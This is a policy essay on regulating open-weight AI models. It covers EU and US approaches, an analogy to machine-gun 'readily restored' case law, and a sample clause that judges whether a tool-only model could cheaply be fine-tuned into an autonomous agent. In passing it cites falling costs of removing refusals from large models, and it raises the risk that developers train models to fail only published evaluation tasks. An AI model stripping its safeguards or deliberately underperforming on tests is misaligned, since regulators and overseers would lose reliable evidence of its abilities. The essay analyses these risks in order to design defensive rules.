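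If one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by another, the Commission's guidelines treat the first company as the provider, not the repository. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

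A more effective rule would be based on what the modified model can do rather than how much computing the modifier used. It could also require repositories to remove versions that fail this standard, and inference providers to check who their users are. Small modifiers could still post files elsewhere or share them privately, and a repository might remove versions that courts or security testers need. These duties would be most useful for models too large to run at home, because most users of an altered copy would need a host, which a regulator can find.

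### Leaving models free and protecting the targets

Some people would rather protect whatever an attacker might target than restrict models at all. Fixing a software flaw, for example, stops attacks that exploit it, whether the attacker used an altered open-weight model, a closed model or no AI. This approach also works against models from countries that ignore the rules, and it keeps all the benefits of open weights. It doesn't rely on restrictions that cheap fine-tuning could remove.

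US policy leans this way. The June order directs agencies to speed up the defence of government computer systems, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, and set up a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. It also makes prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime a priority. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said that a regulatory regime would harm industry and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was agreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that open-weight models help improve security.

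In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a more cautious version of the same position. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, but, as Toh and Jain note, it also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as capabilities grew. Capabilities have grown a good deal since then, so the report now supports monitoring more than inaction.

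Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, but this more recent agreement with the government doesn't fill the gap. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its commitments, which include internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, as voluntary.

How well this approach works depends on the target. Software makers can fix flaws, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, but a person whose photograph someone turns into a sexual image has no comparable defence. Defenders also need time. If an open-weight model is released with new abilities and hospitals take a year to install the fixes, attackers have most of that year to use the model against them. Governments should still protect likely targets, since no other rule will stop every altered model, but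 this isn't enough where the target can't be protected or the fixes come too late.

### A precedent in firearms law

US lawmakers have long had to decide when something permitted is too easy to turn into something forbidden. The federal definition of a machine gun covers any weapon that fires automatically or "can be readily restored" to do so. Disabling a machine gun therefore doesn't make it legal if it would be easy to repair.

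The statute doesn't define "readily", so courts have looked at how much work restoring the weapon would take. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a weapon qualified even though restoring it would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. Another appeals court reached the same conclusion in 2006 about a rifle that could be restored in two hours with ordinary tools. But in *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980), a trial court held that the weapons did not qualify because restoring them would take a master gunsmith and $65,000 of equipment.

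In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006), a third appeals court listed the factors to weigh, including the time, difficulty, skill, equipment and expense involved, whether the necessary parts were available, how much of the weapon had to change, and whether the work would damage it. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court considered related wording and upheld a regulation covering some kits that buyers can readily convert into working guns. One person who had never seen such a kit had completed one in 21 minutes.

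Most of these factors have an equivalent for AI models. Time and equipment correspond to accelerator-hours and memory, parts to training data, and damage to lost ability. The precedent also shows that a legal test can work without a single numerical threshold, as long as the people applying it consider the whole job. A regulator who counted only computing would overlook the skill required, just as a court would if it considered how long a repair took but not whether it needed a master gunsmith.

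The comparison with disabled guns fails in several ways, most importantly because a converted model can be copied. Each owner of a disabled gun has to repair that gun, so if the repair needs an expert, most owners can't do it. But once one team has converted a model, others can download the result without any skill. If the conversion costs $9,000 and 10,000 people download it, that is 90 cents each. So while a court can reasonably consider what an ordinary gun owner could do, an AI regulator has to consider what the most capable likely modifier could do and then publish.

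The word "restored" would also be a problem. It fits a model trained to refuse, because the model still has the ability. It fits a model trained on filtered data less well, since a developer could argue that nobody can restore an ability the model never had. A rule for AI should therefore depend on whether people can readily *give* the model the forbidden capability, by whatever means.

Finally, converting a given model tends to get cheaper over time, while a disabled gun stays about as hard to repair.

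### A sample clause for tool-only models

The following clause applies these lessons to a model that may answer questions but may not act on its own. The figures are only examples. A "covered model" is one the regulator considers capable enough to be dangerous as an agent.

> 1. A developer may publish the weights of a covered model as a tool-only model if independent testers find that people could not readily make it act autonomously.
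> 2. A model acts autonomously if, in any scaffold, it completes at least 20% of the regulator's reference tasks without human help. Each task must take a skilled person at least four hours.
> 3. People could readily make a model act autonomously if a competent team with the weights could do so, by any method, for $100,000 or one tenth of the cost of training an equivalent model, whichever is less. This sum includes computing, data, labour and failed attempts, but excludes anything the public can already get for free.
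> 4. Anyone who publishes a modified version that acts autonomously, or runs one for others, takes on the duties of its developer, however little the modification cost.
> 5. The regulator must review the tasks, the sum and the testing methods at least every six months.

The second paragraph defines autonomy by performance because labels are easy to change. Toh and Jain describe five levels of autonomy, starting with a system that only responds to prompts. The clause sets its limit at roughly the fourth level, where the system works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions. It would still allow a model that makes a single calculation with a tool while a person watches. China's draft also relies on measurements. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that its criteria for agents include task depth, accuracy and success rate, and the ability to operate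 other systems.

The $100,000 budget is about eleven times what Shen and colleagues estimated it would cost to train an open-weight model to match a strong coding agent. For small models, the alternative limit of one tenth of the computing cost of training the model keeps the budget well below the cost of building a new one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens would cost about $183,000 in computing, so testers would get about $18,300.

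Suppose a developer trains a model to use tools, then publishes the weights without a scaffold, the software for running it as an agent. The developer might describe the model as tool-only because the released package can only answer questions. Testers would run the model in several public scaffolds, and if it completed at least a fifth of the tasks in any one of them, it would fail under the rule's second paragraph without any further training.

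Suppose the model writes poor tool calls and loses track of its task in every scaffold. Testers fine-tune it on recordings of a better agent, many of them free, and spend $9,000 in total. If the model then completes a fifth of the tasks, it fails under the third paragraph. A fine-tune this small would not make the person who did it a provider under the EU threshold.

Fine-tuning might instead leave the model completing only 5% of the long reference tasks, in which case the developer could publish it. Shen and colleagues doubled their model's score on a test of software repair, but those problems are often shorter and more clearly defined than the reference tasks would be. Publishing the model would be the right result if long tasks measure the danger well, but not if someone could do serious harm with a thousand short ones. The choice of tasks may therefore matter more than the budget.

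In the third case, testers spend the whole $100,000 without success, and the developer publishes the weights. Another company later spends $5 million on reinforcement learning and produces a capable agent. The original developer has complied with the clause. The second company takes on a developer's duties if it publishes the agent or runs it for customers, even though its training run would be well below the EU threshold for a model the size of Llama 3 70B.

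The clause can't prevent the company from training the agent in secret. If the company publishes the weights illegally, others can copy them, and legal punishment can't undo the release. A government that considers this unacceptable should raise the budget or keep the weights private, because a clause based on conversion cost always allows some conversions.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

A threshold based on the cost of conversion becomes outdated even if the model doesn't change, because computing gets cheaper, researchers find more efficient methods, and people publish data that others previously had to make. When Shen and colleagues released 200,000 recordings, turning many models into coding agents became cheaper that same day. Better AI agents may also reduce the labour needed, and they provide better examples for other models to copy.

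A simple formula gives an idea of how long a restriction will remain above the threshold. If converting a model costs C today, the threshold is B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time in years is

log(C / B) ÷ log(r)

If C is $1 million, B is $100,000 and costs fall threefold a year, the model would stay above the threshold for about two years and one month. Taken at face value, the reported computing prices for removing refusals from 70-billion-parameter models fell about eightyfold in a year. At that rate, the same margin would last about six months. Nobody has measured the rate for agentic skill, so a regulator would have to start with a guess and correct it as new test results come in.

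Nobody can recall published weights, so the regulator also has to allow for falling conversion costs when it approves a release. If the cost of converting a model falls threefold a year, it would have to be $2.7 million today, 27 times the $100,000 threshold, to stay above that threshold for three years. Testers would need to spend about that much to confirm it. A regulator could accept a smaller margin for a model that people are likely to abandon within a year, but popular models remain in use for longer.

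Existing laws provide ways to revise a numerical threshold without passing a new statute. The Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, and SB 53 requires a California state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. China's draft includes a standard that updates automatically because it refers to the world's top ten models, which change as new ones appear. ChinaTalk points out that ranking bodies often disagree, and that a developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

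A standard that follows the leading models could also let a model drop out of the category while remaining just as able to cause harm. The AI Act also compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time. The sample clause avoids this problem by using fixed tasks, which the regulator should make easier or harder only when it has evidence that the danger has changed.

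Developers need to know the threshold in advance, but publishing the reference tasks would let them train a model to fail only those tasks. De Mooy describes a precedent in export controls, where governments published limits such as the length of encryption keys but kept their assessment methods secret. A regulator could similarly publish the budget, the pass mark and a few sample tasks, and keep the rest private.

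When the regulator tightens the threshold, some models that passed earlier will fail the new test. The regulator can't retrieve the copies that people already have, but it can tell repositories to stop offering the weights and inference providers to stop running converted versions. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. The replacement would attract ordinary users, who otherwise have little reason to give up a model that still works.
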